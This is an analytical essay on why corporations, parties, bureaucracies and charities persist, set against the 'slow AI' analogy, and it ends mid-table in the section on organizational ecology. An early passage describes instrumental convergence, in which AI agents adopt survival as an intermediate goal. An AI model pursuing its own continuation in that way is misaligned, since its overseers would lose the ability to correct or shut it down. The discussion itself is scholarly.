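# Corporations and bureaucracies as self-perpetuating artificial agents, and the "slow AI" analogy

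## What it means to say that an organization keeps itself going

An organization is a lasting group with roles, rules and resources, such as a firm, a public agency, a party, a charity or a state. Organizations often outlive their founders, and for more than a century sociologists have suspected that some persist for reasons that have little to do with their official purpose. More recent writers compare organizations to artificial intelligence (AI). The novelist Charles Stross calls corporations slow AIs, and the political theorist David Runciman, who builds on Thomas Hobbes's picture of the state as an artificial man, counts modern states and corporations among the forerunners of thinking machines. Both comparisons rely on the idea that an organization can keep itself going. That idea can mean several different things, which the example of an ordinary company can illustrate.

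### A company that has replaced everyone

Suppose two brothers set up a printing company in 1956. The company buys a workshop, and decades later it borrows from a bank to pay for new presses. The brothers die, their heirs sell the shares to strangers, and everyone the brothers hired retires. The company still owns the workshop and has to repay the loan.

Lawyers explain this by treating the company as a legal person, an entity that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. The company, not the brothers, owned the workshop and owed the loan. StudyLight's *Corporation*, an old encyclopedia entry, gives the English rule that members have no rights in the corporation's land and, as individuals, no duty to pay its debts. Britain's *Companies Act 2006* includes changes of membership in its description of a company, which consists of the founders and "such other persons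 as may from time to time become members". The official note to the Act adds that the company is distinct from its managers as well as its owners.

The legal name for this continuation through every change of membership is perpetual succession. The *Joint Stock Companies Act 1856*, in the Irish Statute Book, shows that it relied on record-keeping. Each company had to keep a register of its shareholders' names, the number of shares each held, and the dates on which they joined and left. Someone who sold a share still counted as its holder until the buyer's name was entered in the register. When the buyer replaced the seller, nobody had to redraw the deeds or the loan agreement, because they were in the company's name.

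Stewart Kyd, who wrote the first English treatise on corporate law in the 1790s, put all of this into one definition, which Stross took up two centuries later. Kyd defined a corporation as "a collection of many individuals united into one body", with its own name and "perpetual succession under an artificial form". The law, he wrote, lets it act in several respects as an individual does, above all by holding property, taking on obligations and going to court.

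In the US Supreme Court case *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809), opposing lawyers disagreed about whether a corporation is one body or many people. Georgia's officers had taken two thousand dollars in silver from the bank's Savannah branch after the bank refused to pay a state tax, and the dispute was over whether a corporation could sue in a federal court. Binney, for the bank, quoted Kyd and argued that a corporation is a visible collection of men, which would be extinct if all its members died. Key, for the other side, described an invisible body that exists only in law and "never dies."

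Binney had the better of this particular point. Perpetual succession is a permission. It lets a company carry on when members leave, but somebody still has to find the next ones. (The bank itself closed in 1811, when Congress let its charter run out.)

Before 1844 a British company could incorporate only by royal charter or a private act of Parliament, and only about a hundred did so between 1801 and 1844. The Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 let companies incorporate by registering instead. They paid £5 for provisional registration and another £5 for complete registration, which gave them corporate status. Parliament's stated aim, in the preamble reproduced in O'Reilly's *Joint Stock Companies Act*, was to "invest such Companies with the Qualities and Incidents of Corporations".

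The 1844 Act did not include limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they have put in or promised to put in. Under that rule, if the printing company fails, the bank can take the workshop but not the shareholders' houses. Parliament allowed limited liability in 1855, and the following year it let any seven people with a lawful purpose form a company with or without it. A company can therefore last without limited liability, but the rule makes members easier to replace, because a stranger will buy a share more readily when the purchase cannot ruin him.

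### Lasting, acting and self-maintenance

We can make three separate claims about the printing company: that it has lasted, that it has looked after itself, and that it wanted to. Each can be true when the others are false, though it is easy to infer the second from the first and the third from the second.

An organization lasts if it only stays in existence while its people change. A dormant company can last for years because an outside accountant files a form annually to keep it on the register. It may own one strip of land, employ nobody and decide nothing. It has no goals or activity of its own, so it does nothing to keep itself going.

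An organization can act much like an agent without keeping itself going. An agent here is a system that forms something like beliefs and goals and acts on them. A commission of inquiry into a rail crash, for example, hears evidence, settles on an account of what went wrong, uses that account to decide whom to question next, and publishes its findings. It behaves much like an agent while it sits, but a government appoints its members, pays its bills and closes it after a year.

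Self-maintenance, or self-perpetuation, means that an organization's own activity helps to keep it in existence, whether or not anyone intends this. A babysitting circle can maintain itself with little or no agency, and without a committee or a plan. Parents earn a token for each evening they sit for another family, and they can spend tokens only inside the circle, so every evening of babysitting gives somebody a reason to take part in another. The circle can still be gone in three years, when the original families' children have grown up and no new families have joined.

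An organization's legal personality doesn't settle whether it keeps itself going. Simon Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, points out that states have given legal personality to temples in India and to a river in New Zealand. The river can be represented in court without anyone believing that it has opinions.

But the lawyers' account does contain something close to self-maintenance. In his history of corporations, finished in 1897 (Batoche Books edition, 2001), John P. Davis lists three linked attributes among those that make a corporation. It is autonomous, self-sufficient and self-renewing. By self-renewing he meant that the group must be able to replace its own members. A body that loses an essential part and cannot replace it dissolves, so courts read a power to fill vacancies into charters that omitted one.

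Davis's history also shows how an outsider can take the power away. In 1684 Charles II threatened London's livery companies, the old trade guilds, with a lawsuit to make them give up their charters and accept new ones. The companies then had to submit the names of their wardens and clerks to the king and, if he rejected any, elect others until he approved. A company could still last on those terms, but it could no longer renew itself on its own. Davis is describing powers, but we have to study an organization's behaviour, rather than its charter, to learn whether it uses them and why anyone inside it bothers to.

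### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for why an organization keeps itself going is that its members are protecting themselves. If the printing company closes, the manager loses a salary at 58, the press operators lose the one place that needs their skill, and the chairman loses some of his standing in the town. Each has a reason to argue for one more year, even without caring about the company itself.

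A different answer is that an organization can usually do more of whatever it is for next year if it still exists. A hospital and a tobacco firm have very different purposes, but both need cash, staff and a legal right to operate. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals tend to adopt the same intermediate ones, and survival is the standard example. The agents don't need to want survival for its own sake. Survival is a useful means only when the goal is more likely to be met if the organization continues than if it closes and hands its money and work to others. This is normally true, but not when another body would do the work better. Once the work is finished, continuing doesn't make the goal any more likely to be met and only costs money.

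Organizations may also do nothing special to survive, and observers may be seeing a biased sample. This would be selection, in which a population changes because some of its members last longer than others. In an invented population of 1,000 firms, half run a 10 per cent risk of closing each year, the other half run a 2 per cent risk, and no firm ever changes. After fifty years, about 182 of the lower-risk firms and about 3 of the higher-risk firms remain, and the average yearly risk among surviving firms has fallen from 6 per cent to about 2.1 per cent. An observer who saw only the survivors might well conclude that old firms have learned how to survive, although none has learned anything. Organizational ecologists, who study firms as biologists study populations, have formalized this idea.

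The law also makes continuation the default. The Delaware Code gives every company incorporated in that US state perpetual succession unless its founding certificate states a limited period. Ending a company therefore takes a decision and some paperwork, while continuing takes much less. Davis calls this arrangement "Voluntary Inception — Compulsory Endurance". People are free to form a corporation, but once they have, they are bound by it until they forfeit the charter through misuse or disuse, or dissolve the corporation as the state prescribes.

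### What would tell them apart

All four can be at work in the same company, so the useful question is how much each contributes. An organization's long survival is almost no evidence about that, because all four predict it.

If an organization resists closure because its members are protecting themselves, the resistance should rise and fall with what they stand to lose. The cleanest test would be to guarantee every employee an equally good job elsewhere and then propose closing the organization. If the objections disappeared, concern about jobs was the reason for them. Real cases are harder to interpret, partly because the people with the most to lose have often devoted their careers to the organization's purpose and believe in it too.

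Instrumental convergence makes the more specific prediction that an organization will try to survive because surviving serves its goal. This can be tested when closing would serve the goal better, as when a small charity could pass its funds to a larger one that does the same work at half the cost. The charity would close if it were guided by its goal, but would find reasons to stay open if its priority were keeping its staff employed. Organizations that have finished their task provide a similar test. One that carries on after success has not been using survival as a means to that success, though it may have taken up a new goal, in which case the test has to be repeated for that goal.

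Selection does not predict how hard any single organization will fight to survive, so interviews and case studies cannot confirm it. Testing it requires a list of every organization founded in some period, including those that have closed, with dates. If the risk of closing stays flat within each type of organization while the average for the whole population falls with age, selection explains the fall. If individual organizations become safer as they age, something other than selection is lowering their risk. Much popular writing about immortal bureaucracies relies on collections of famous old institutions, which cannot show either pattern.

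To test how much the legal default matters, we can compare organizations whose founding documents set an end date with similar ones whose documents don't. If a company quietly winds up when the date arrives, the default mattered a great deal. If its directors instead spend the last two years lobbying for an extension, the default would only have saved them that effort. Davis observed that perpetual corporations usually appear in periods of expansion, and corporations with a fixed and shorter life in settled times. But founders in a boom probably differ from founders in quiet years in other ways as well, so this variation is weak evidence taken alone. The default also explains existence on paper much better than it explains activity. It can account for the dormant company with its strip of land, but not for why people still turn up to work at the printing works.

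### Beyond any member's intent

People who compare organizations to machines often add that organizations preserve themselves in ways that go beyond what any member intends. This claim has a weak sense and a strong sense, and most of the confusion about it comes from treating evidence for the weak sense as evidence for the strong one.

In the weak sense, an organization keeps itself going when its members' actions sustain it, even though none of them planned that result. A company can reach its seventieth year because its press operators want their wages and its chairman wants his perks. A traffic jam is also an unintended result of what many people do, and no one thinks it has wishes. In the strong sense, the organization has aims of its own, which are not just the aims of its members.

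Legal theorists have a similar dispute, and Chesterman describes three views of the corporation. Aggregate theories treat it as shorthand for a web of private agreements, and fiction theories treat it as a creation of the state. Realist theories hold that it comes to have interests and an identity of its own, which is the strong sense or close to it. He notes that the realist view appeals more to theorists and sociologists than to legislators and judges.

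Three of the four explanations support at most the weak sense. Self-protection by members sometimes doesn't support even that, because staff who march to save their agency openly intend its survival. Selection requires no aims at all. Legislators who set the legal default intended companies in general to continue, but nobody need have intended it for any particular company. Only instrumental convergence could support the strong sense, and only if the organization itself holds the goal and acts on it. If the directors do the reasoning, the intention that the company survive is theirs.

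It is also not enough that a group's decision differs from what each member wanted. Davis accepted that a group's will may not coincide completely with that of any one member, and he still called the artificial person a legal fiction. Those two views are consistent. If three directors want to spend £2,000, £5,000 and £11,000, they may agree to spend the average, £6,000. None of them wanted that figure, but anyone who knows the three wishes and the rule can work it out.

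The evidence for the strong sense would be better if an aim persisted after every original member had left, and the organization found new ways to pursue it when someone blocked the old ones. But the aim could still be the members' own, since recruiters may hire people who already share it, or newcomers may adopt it because their pay depends on it.

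## Studies of organizations that outlived their purpose, from 1911

In 1911 the German Social Democratic Party was the largest socialist party in the world. Its programme committed it to replacing capitalism, and it employed a growing number of full-time officials. Robert Michels published a book that year, abridged in English as *Oligarchy*, which argued that every large organization falls under the control of a small group of professional leaders. He had seen this happen in the party, where he was an active member from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024).

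### How a party becomes an end in itself

Michels first argues that ten thousand people cannot meet regularly in one place, hear one speaker or look into every quarrel between two members, so they have to choose delegates. At first they keep the delegates under tight control. In the early leagues of Italian farm workers, a chief needed four-fifths of the votes, and every member had to sign a written authorization before he could negotiate over wages. Some early English trade unions chose delegates by rotation or by lot.

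These methods stop working when the job gets harder. A union secretary has to know some law and write a good letter, so the post can't be filled by lot. From 1906 the German party helped pay for a school in Berlin that trained officials. Of the 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found jobs in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual work. Michels noted that students who went back tended to resent the party for it.

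By this stage, party officials earn their living from their posts. The party's early local agents kept their ordinary trades and received little or nothing for party work, but their successors were full-time politicians on salaries. Members with jobs of their own cannot follow everything a full-time official does, so they settle for summary reports. Committees discuss the important questions in private, and delegates who have held a post for years come to think they have a right to it.

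Michels also argued that the people who control the party change what it is for. *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* summarizes his view that, for the small elite at the top, the party stopped being a means to revolution and became an end in itself. Sociologists call this goal displacement.

An official who depends on a party salary to pay his rent has a reason to avoid anything that might get the party banned, especially a serious attempt at revolution. Belief can also lead people to protect the party. Michels reports that even the most radical socialists accepted the loss of democracy inside the party, because they saw organization as the only means to socialism and so thought that the party already contained the revolution. Someone who believes this can put the party's safety first in every decision and sincerely think he is pursuing its goal.

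Some officials protect the party to protect their own salaries, a motive that would not carry over unchanged to AI staff, who don't live on a salary. Others believe in the party's aims and protect it as a means to them, since a party has to exist in order to win. They go wrong when nobody checks any longer whether the party's survival still serves those aims. To tell the two motives apart, we would need a moment when protecting the party clearly conflicted with pursuing its aims. August 1914 came close. The party's deputies voted to fund the war after years of opposing militarism, and some of them feared that the government would otherwise suppress the party. But many also believed that Germany had to defend itself against Russia, so the vote doesn't show which motive drove them.

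Michels called his conclusion an iron law, though he based it on one party and some trade unions. Jacobin grants him "at least a tendency" for professional functionaries to dominate large parties, and his evidence supports little more than that. Scholars also disagree about what he meant. John D. May, in *Democracy, Organization, Michels*, argues that Michels's book takes a favourable view of how compatible organization and democracy can be.

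### Why Weber thought a bureaucracy was hard to destroy

Max Weber, the German sociologist who had encouraged Michels's work, argued that bureaucracies last because they are useful to people outside them. He defined a bureaucracy as a body of trained, full-time officials who have fixed duties, follow written rules and keep files. At a conference in Vienna, he called the advance of bureaucracy irresistible and said that no machinery in the world works as precisely or as cheaply as "this human machine" (Weber, 1909, *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909*).

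In a later essay on Germany's parliament, Weber called bureaucracy a living machine. It is living only in the sense that its parts are people. He argued that a factory machine is intelligence fixed in metal, since engineers put their knowledge into it and workers then have to fit in with it. A bureaucracy is likewise intelligence fixed in trained skills, divided responsibilities, rules and ranks. Someone who joins a tax office takes over an existing post, procedure and set of unfinished cases.

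Weber wrote that in a modern state "the actual ruler is necessarily and unavoidably the bureaucracy", and he gave several connected reasons why it is hard to destroy. Rules divide the work into small posts, so no single official can do much alone or stop the work by leaving. Files let a successor pick up any case. Officials depend on their posts for a salary and a career, so they keep working under almost any master. Courts, armies, schools and taxpayers come to rely on work that only these officials know how to do. Whoever takes power, even an invading army, therefore finds it easier to give the officials new orders than to replace them. France went through several changes of regime after Napoleon and kept much the same administration.

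None of the four earlier explanations fully covers this case. The officials' careers play a part, but the bureaucracy survives mainly because outsiders cannot manage without its service. This still counts as self-perpetuation in the weak sense, because the bureaucracy's ordinary activity creates the dependence that keeps it going, even if nobody intends that result.

Weber's argument explains why a state keeps its tax collectors and their files, but not why it should keep any particular tax office. This limit matters a good deal when we count agencies, because a new government can merge three ministries into one, retain every clerk, and lose nothing that Weber thought indispensable.

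### What the polio foundation did after the vaccine

The best-known study of an organization that finished its job is about an American charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. Infantile paralysis is an old name for polio. President Franklin Roosevelt, who had contracted polio himself, started the foundation, which officially launched on 3 January 1938 (Waxman, 2018). The comedian Eddie Cantor asked radio listeners to mail their dimes to the White House and called the appeal the March of Dimes, which became the foundation's official name in 1979 (March of Dimes). For 17 years the foundation paid for vaccine research while its volunteers helped patients, and in 1955 a large trial showed that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked.

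In 1957, the Columbia University sociologist David Sills published *The Volunteers*, a study of the foundation and the people who gave it their time. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes how success forced the foundation to ask what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done the job. Sills's study is unusually useful because he wrote it after the vaccine but before the foundation had chosen another cause, so he was not explaining its survival in hindsight.

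The foundation had a lot to lose by closing. Its president, Basil O'Connor, had built up a network of local chapters, and it had thousands of volunteers, a name that most Americans knew, and a method of raising small sums from very many people. *Dimes Goal*, a newspaper notice from one of its annual drives, gives a target of $64 million and quotes the medical director, Hart Van Riper, as saying that most polio patients needed financial help from the March of Dimes. A vaccine prevents new cases but does not help people already paralysed, so in the late 1950s the foundation still had some of its original work to do.

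There was much less polio every year, though, and in 1958 the foundation announced a new programme. According to EBSCO's *March of Dimes begins*, it turned to birth defects, premature births and infant mortality instead of ending its fund-raising. O'Connor was still in charge. He had been a friend of Roosevelt's and was president of the foundation for over thirty years, according to *Presidents and Pandemics* by potus-geeks. The national leadership chose the new cause, and the volunteers could accept it or leave.

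The foundation reached its goal and openly adopted another, which sociologists call goal succession, so a donor in 1960 could find out what the money was for and refuse to give it. By contrast, the party leaders Michels described kept the old goal on paper and, if he was right, quietly stopped pursuing it.

Self-interest must be part of the explanation, since O'Connor and the headquarters staff had positions and status to lose. But most of the people involved were unpaid, and a volunteer who collected dimes along her street every January could have done the same for another charity, with the same friends.

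Instrumental convergence could explain the foundation's survival, since a national fund-raising network is useful against almost any disease, but only if O'Connor and his colleagues had held some wider aim all along, such as protecting children's health. If the foundation took up birth defects only in 1958, that goal cannot explain why it stayed open until then. They must also have judged that their own organization would serve the wider aim better than handing its money and volunteer lists to somebody else. They may well have been right, because a rival would have needed years to build anything similar. But a leadership that simply didn't want to close would have made the same decision and given the same reasons for it.

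The legal default contributed little to the foundation's survival. It let the foundation continue without asking permission, but the foundation still had to find a new cause and persuade people to collect for it. One surviving charity is too little evidence to tell whether selection was at work. Most plausibly, the people who had something to lose also had a decent argument for carrying on, because the foundation had a volunteer network. A charity with the same leaders and no chapters would have had far less reason to look for another disease.

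### Parkinson's Admiralty officials

In 1955 the naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson published a satirical essay in *The Economist* that popularized the idea of self-perpetuating bureaucracy more than any of this research did. He proposed that officials like to acquire subordinates and make work for one another, so staff numbers grow whether or not the work increases. His main example was the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy. Between 1914 and 1928 the number of Admiralty officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569, while the number of large warships in service fell from 62 to 20 and the number of officers and men fell by nearly a third.

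That is growth of about 4 per cent a year, but it is based on two dates and one department. A world war fell between those dates, and a count of battleships leaves out the work of administering submarines, aircraft and wireless. Parkinson's figures also measure growth rather than survival, and an office that doubles its staff can still close the following year.

### Counting dead agencies

*Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) was the first serious attempt to measure how often public bodies survive. Its foreword describes the belief that government organizations are nearly indestructible as entrenched, and notes how little systematic evidence supported it. Herbert Kaufman, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, took 175 United States federal agencies that existed in 1923 and checked which still existed in 1973. He counted an agency as surviving if a recognizable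 unit had continued, even under a new name or with new duties. Only 27 had gone, which is 15 per cent in fifty years, or about a third of one per cent a year.

Reason's *Are Government Organization Immortal?; Bureaucracy*, a magazine review, took this as a yes to the question in the title. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reads Kaufman more carefully, as saying that agencies are durable without being immortal, and then disputes the durability. (He also reports the result as 27 of 421, which sounds far more dramatic than 15 per cent. The larger number includes agencies that appear only on the 1973 list. They were bound to be alive in 1973, so including them can only make death look rarer.)

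Lewis's main objection is that Kaufman compared lists of agencies from 1923 and 1973, and so missed any that were created and closed in between. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments, and these agencies may be more fragile. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, quote Kaufman's own admission that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity". They add that many of his agencies carried out core functions of the state, which governments seldom give up.

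Lewis instead collected every agency he could find in the official *United States Government Manual* that was founded between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory bodies, research institutes and a few other types. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. His article gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 is 59 per cent of 426, and *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's report on the study, also gives 59 per cent. The agencies had existed for a combined 6,550 years, so on average just under 4 per cent ended each year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate.

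Boin and colleagues studied the 63 federal organizations created between 1933 and 1936, during Roosevelt's first term, when his New Deal programmes were rapidly expanding the government. By 2007 only 16 were left. More than half had lasted no longer than 12 years, and nearly all of these had ended between Kaufman's two dates, so his method could not detect them. Another 20 lasted at least fifty years, and few ended at ages in between.

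Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Organizational Demography*, later reviewed studies that included research from Europe and found that on average 54 per cent of the organizations had ended during the period observed, or about 1.5 per cent a year.

| Count | Agencies | What counted as an end | Share ended | Rough yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 alive in 1923, checked in 1973 | No recognizable unit left | 15% | 0.3% |
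| Boin and colleagues | 63 founded 1933–36, followed to 2007 | Abolition, merger or split | 75% | 2.5% |
| Lewis | 426 founded 1946–97 | Abolition, or a new name, location and functions | 59% | 3.8% |
| Kuipers and colleagues | Average of several studies | Varies | 54% | 1.5% |

### What counts as a death

Kaufman's and Lewis's results differ partly because they chose different agencies and partly because they defined an ending differently. Lewis counts an agency as dead if the government abolished it and all its functions. He also counts it as dead if its name, its place in the government and its functions all changed, even if some of the staff and work carried on. He doesn't count a change of name alone or the transfer of a whole agency into a larger one.

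Three cases from 1995 show how much this covers. Congress abolished the Bureau of Mines, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs within three months. It also ended the National Biological Service, but most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission, it set up the Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. Lewis does not say how many of his 251 endings resembled the Bureau of Mines, and he accepts that Congress rarely gives up a function once it has taken it on. So 59 per cent is much too high an estimate of how often the work itself stopped.

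Kuipers and colleagues trace the disagreement to what researchers want to explain. Those who study political control treat almost any restructuring as an ending, because it shows politicians using their power. In one such study, a new name for the Dutch air traffic control body counted as the end of one form and the start of another. Researchers who study institutions follow a single organization through all its changes. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a New Deal body, began by working on flood control, soil erosion and hydroelectric power, and was running nuclear power stations fifty years later. These researchers would count it as one organization throughout, while a researcher studying political control might count several.

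Both definitions are valid, but they count different things as self-perpetuation. Suppose a government merges a fisheries agency into an agriculture ministry and keeps all the staff. If the staff only wanted to protect their jobs, they have succeeded. But the agency no longer makes its own decisions, so if it had been maintaining itself as a separate body, it has failed. Weber would have expected this outcome to be common, and it seems to be in the American record.

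### Political protection or self-maintenance

Lewis also estimated how different conditions change the hazard rate, the chance that a surviving agency will end in a given year. The rate was about 67 per cent higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress, and more than doubled in wartime, when presidents reorganize the government. Agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive order.

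An agency created while one party controls the presidency and Congress is most at risk when the other party later controls both. Lewis estimates that agencies in this position are about 20 per cent less likely to survive ten years. The US Agency for International Development, founded under a Democratic president and Congress in 1961, was in this position in July 2025, when it stopped running foreign aid and the State Department took over what remained.

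Governments also close agencies that their own party created. Boin and colleagues found that Democratic presidents and Congresses abolished 83 per cent of the New Deal organizations that ended, while Ronald Reagan's administration, which had promised to cut bureaucracy, abolished none. The eight bodies that provided relief from the Depression lasted about 8 years on average, against 31 for the rest. We would expect this if governments close agencies once the need for them has passed, and it is a useful contrast with the March of Dimes. But the eight bodies that rested on executive or departmental orders lasted about as briefly, and with groups this small it is hard to tell whether agencies closed because their work was finished or because their legal basis was weak.

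The Federal Helium Reserve is one counterexample. The government created it in the 1920s to supply helium for its airships, and it outlasted them by decades before Congress moved to eliminate it in 1995.

These studies also allow a rough version of the test of legal defaults, which compares organizations with and without an end date. Boin and colleagues found that the 11 New Deal bodies with a built-in end date lasted about 22 years on average, against 30 for the others. Lewis estimated that agencies designed to be temporary had nearly four times the hazard rate of the rest. End dates matter, but the 22-year average suggests that legislators often extend them.

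Evidence of self-maintenance is harder to find in the figures. If agencies survive because their staff fight for them, those with more money and people should survive better, since they have more to fight with and more jobs at stake. Lewis used a separate line in the federal budget to indicate size and found at most a slight advantage. When he used the amount of money instead, he found no clear effect. A budget is a crude measure of an agency's ability to defend itself, but a strong effect should still have been detectable.

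The economist Anthony Downs wrote in 1967 that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die, which is what we would see if agencies got steadily better at protecting themselves. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested this on agencies founded after 1946 and found that the risk of being closed does not simply fall with age. They argue that an agency's first years are comparatively safe because politicians need time to learn how it performs before they decide to close it. Their model also predicts fewer closures when the deficit is high, because closing an agency costs money. Kuipers and colleagues likewise report that agencies are especially at risk between roughly their fifth and tenth years, when many of their original supporters have left office, and that their chances improve in old age. The later improvement could mean that old agencies have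 become better at protecting themselves, or only that the weak ones have already closed.

There is better evidence that founders can build protection in. Boin and colleagues describe further work by Lewis, who found that agencies outside the existing hierarchy, with leaders on fixed terms and limits on party appointments, ran a lower risk of closure. If so, protected agencies will make up a growing share of those that survive over time, even if no agency defends itself. This is selection, and in this case we know the advantage came from the politicians who designed the agencies. The protection is not complete, since in the New Deal group distance from the president was a disadvantage for the first six years and an advantage only later.

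Overall, political protection explains the survival of American agencies better than self-maintenance does, but the two overlap because an agency can help produce its own protection. Lewis suggests that agencies with a basis in law last longer partly because they are better able to win support on the congressional committees that authorize and fund their work. An official who spends twenty years helping a committee chairman is maintaining the agency, but her work would appear in the data as a friendly Congress. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to record what agencies did when threatened with closure, and compare agencies with the same legal footing and the same party in power.

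## Organizational ecology and the selection of firms that resist change, from 1977

Selection may favour government agencies whose founders protected them from closure. In the 1970s the American sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that selection also explains much of how organizations in general change. Their approach became known as organizational ecology. Researchers who use it trace whole populations, such as every newspaper or brewery that ever opened in a given place, and estimate what raised or lowered the risk of closing.

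### Replacement instead of adaptation

Most writers on management assumed in 1977, as many still do, that organizations adapt. On this view, managers watch for threats and opportunities, choose a strategy and rearrange the firm to carry it out. Hannan and Freeman (1977), in *The population ecology of organizations*, accepted that this happens but saw no reason to think it explains most of the differences between organizations. An industry can also change because firms of one kind close and firms of another kind open.

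Suppose a town has forty restaurants in 1990, thirty with waiters and ten that sell only takeaways. In 2020 it again has forty, but now ten have waiters and thirty sell only takeaways. Twenty owners may have dismissed their waiters and switched to takeaways, or twenty restaurants with waiters may have closed and twenty new takeaways opened, without any business changing what it did. The totals are the same either way, so we need a record of each business to know which happened. Only the first explanation requires existing owners to have seen the change coming and responded to it.

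Organizational ecologists set out to answer the question "why are there so many kinds of organizations?" (quoted in Haveman and David, 2008, *Ecologists and institutionalists*). Hannan and Freeman looked for the answer mainly in the rates at which organizations of each kind open and close, because they thought established organizations find it hard to change.

Hannan and Freeman gave several reasons why organizations have trouble changing. An organization has already spent money on machines and trained staff suited to one kind of work. Its leaders hear only part of what happens below them. A reorganization hurts particular departments at once, while its benefits are general and come later, so those departments have good reason to resist. People also come to see the existing arrangements as the only proper ones. Few research universities with falling enrolments, for example, would seriously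 consider giving up teaching. Laws and taxes can make it expensive to enter or leave a market, and an organization that abandons what people trusted it to do may lose their support.

### How selection could produce inertia

In 1977 Hannan and Freeman took it as a starting point that organizations are slow to change. In 1984 they tried to explain why, and argued that selection had removed many of the organizations that changed more readily. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, described the 1984 argument before testing it on American airlines.

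The argument begins with two advantages that formal organizations have over loose groups of people: they perform more reliably, and they are better at accounting for what they do. Customers may value reliability even when it is wasteful. Eastern Airlines guaranteed a seat to everyone who turned up for its shuttle, and on 12 June 1961 it provided an extra aircraft for a single passenger. The publicity more than made up for the cost of the flight. Organizations account for their actions by documenting how they used their resources and which rules they followed. Patients want a licensed doctor who uses accepted methods, and a hospital that can show it provided one is safer from complaints, even when the patient does not recover.

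An organization can do these things only if it works much the same way from day to day. Eastern could guarantee a seat because its crews, schedules and spare aircraft followed the same routine every week. Hannan and Freeman therefore said that an organization's structure must be reproducible, meaning the organization can recreate it each day as shifts end and staff leave. Organizations achieve this by formalizing their goals and standardizing their routines.

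The formal goals and standard routines that make an organization reliable are also hard to change, partly because staff come to have an interest in keeping them. If customers, investors and regulators keep abandoning unreliable organizations, those that remain will tend to be rigid, whether or not anyone prefers rigidity.

Hannan and Freeman called the result structural inertia. By their definition, an organization has high inertia when it reorganizes much more slowly than the conditions around it change. Three years may be fast enough for a parish council to rearrange its committees, but it is probably too slow for a phone manufacturer to change its product.

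Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, later formalized the argument and proved from their assumptions that median inertia rises over time in a closed population of organizations. The effect is stronger when an organization's parts depend on one another in intricate ways and its members can't easily see how, because a change in one department may then force unplanned changes in others. The theorem assumes that change is dangerous, and that assumption has to be tested with data.

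### Which changes should be dangerous

Hannan and Freeman thought only some changes were risky, and they distinguished an organization's core from its periphery. The core consists of four things: its stated goals, its forms of authority, its main technology (including the skills of its staff), and its marketing strategy, in the broad sense of whom it serves and how it attracts resources. Peripheral features protect the core or connect it to the outside world. For example, a brewery changes its periphery when it invites its banker onto the board, and its core when it gives up beer for mineral water.

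Hannan and Freeman expected a change to an organization's core to raise its risk of failure, because the change makes the organization less reliable for a while. Staff have to learn new jobs, old customers may leave, and new customers have no record to judge it by. Complex organizations should be at greater risk because they take longer to reorganize, which prolongs the danger. Hannan and Freeman also expected old and large organizations to change their cores less often than young and small ones.

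By this reasoning, the March of Dimes took a serious risk when it replaced polio with birth defects in 1958, since its stated goal was part of its core. But it changed little else in its core, and with polio disappearing, keeping the old goal would surely have been more dangerous. The risk of a change depends on what would have happened without it, so it is hard to compare organizations that changed with those that did not. The party leaders Michels described took a safer course by leaving the stated goal unchanged, and it kept attracting members and money.

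### The risks of being new, and of being one of many

If reliability takes time to build, new organizations should fail most often. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe had named this the liability of newness in 1965. According to *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990), he argued that people in a new organization are still learning their roles and how to work together, and that they have to win customers from rivals those customers already know. Hannan and Freeman added that an organization's structure becomes more reproducible with age, so its risk of ending should fall as its inertia rises.

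Many studies did find that the hazard rate falls with age, and Singh and Lumsden thought in 1990 that most of the evidence supported this. But Hannan reports in *Research*, an account of his own work, that when he and two colleagues allowed for changes in size in a 1994 analysis, the pattern reversed, and older organizations were at greater risk than younger ones of the same size. Older organizations tend to be larger, and larger ones tend to be safer, so the apparent benefit of experience may have come from growth.

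Hannan also argued that the rates at which organizations are founded and fail depend on density, the number of organizations of the same kind. When the first few credit unions open, savers and officials hardly know what a credit union is. Each new one makes the idea more familiar, so more people start them and fewer of them fail. Once credit unions are well known, additional ones mostly compete for the same savers, so fewer open and more fail. Singh and Lumsden considered the evidence for this rise and fall in foundings strong.

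### What survivors look like when no firm changes

The standard survival formula lets us work out how many firms should reach a great age by luck alone. If every firm in a group faces a constant hazard rate *h*, the share still alive after *t* years is:

S(t) = exp(−ht)

The same formula describes radioactive decay. The group loses the same fraction of its remaining members each year, however old they are. Its half-life, the time for half the firms to disappear, is about 0.693 divided by *h*.

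Suppose 32,000 firms open in the same year with a half-life of ten years. The hazard rate is then about 0.069, which gives each firm a 6.7 per cent chance of closing in any year. After ten years 16,000 firms remain, and after twenty years 8,000. A century contains ten halvings, so about 31 firms reach the age of 100. These firms ran the same risk each year as all the others and survived by luck, although an observer might attribute their long lives to some special quality.

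Now suppose firms do differ, but less sharply than in the earlier example of selection. Of 1,000 new firms, 500 have a hazard rate of 0.05 a year, perhaps because they own their premises, and the other 500, which rent, have a rate of 0.10.

| Years since founding | Low-hazard firms left | High-hazard firms left | Low-hazard share | Average hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
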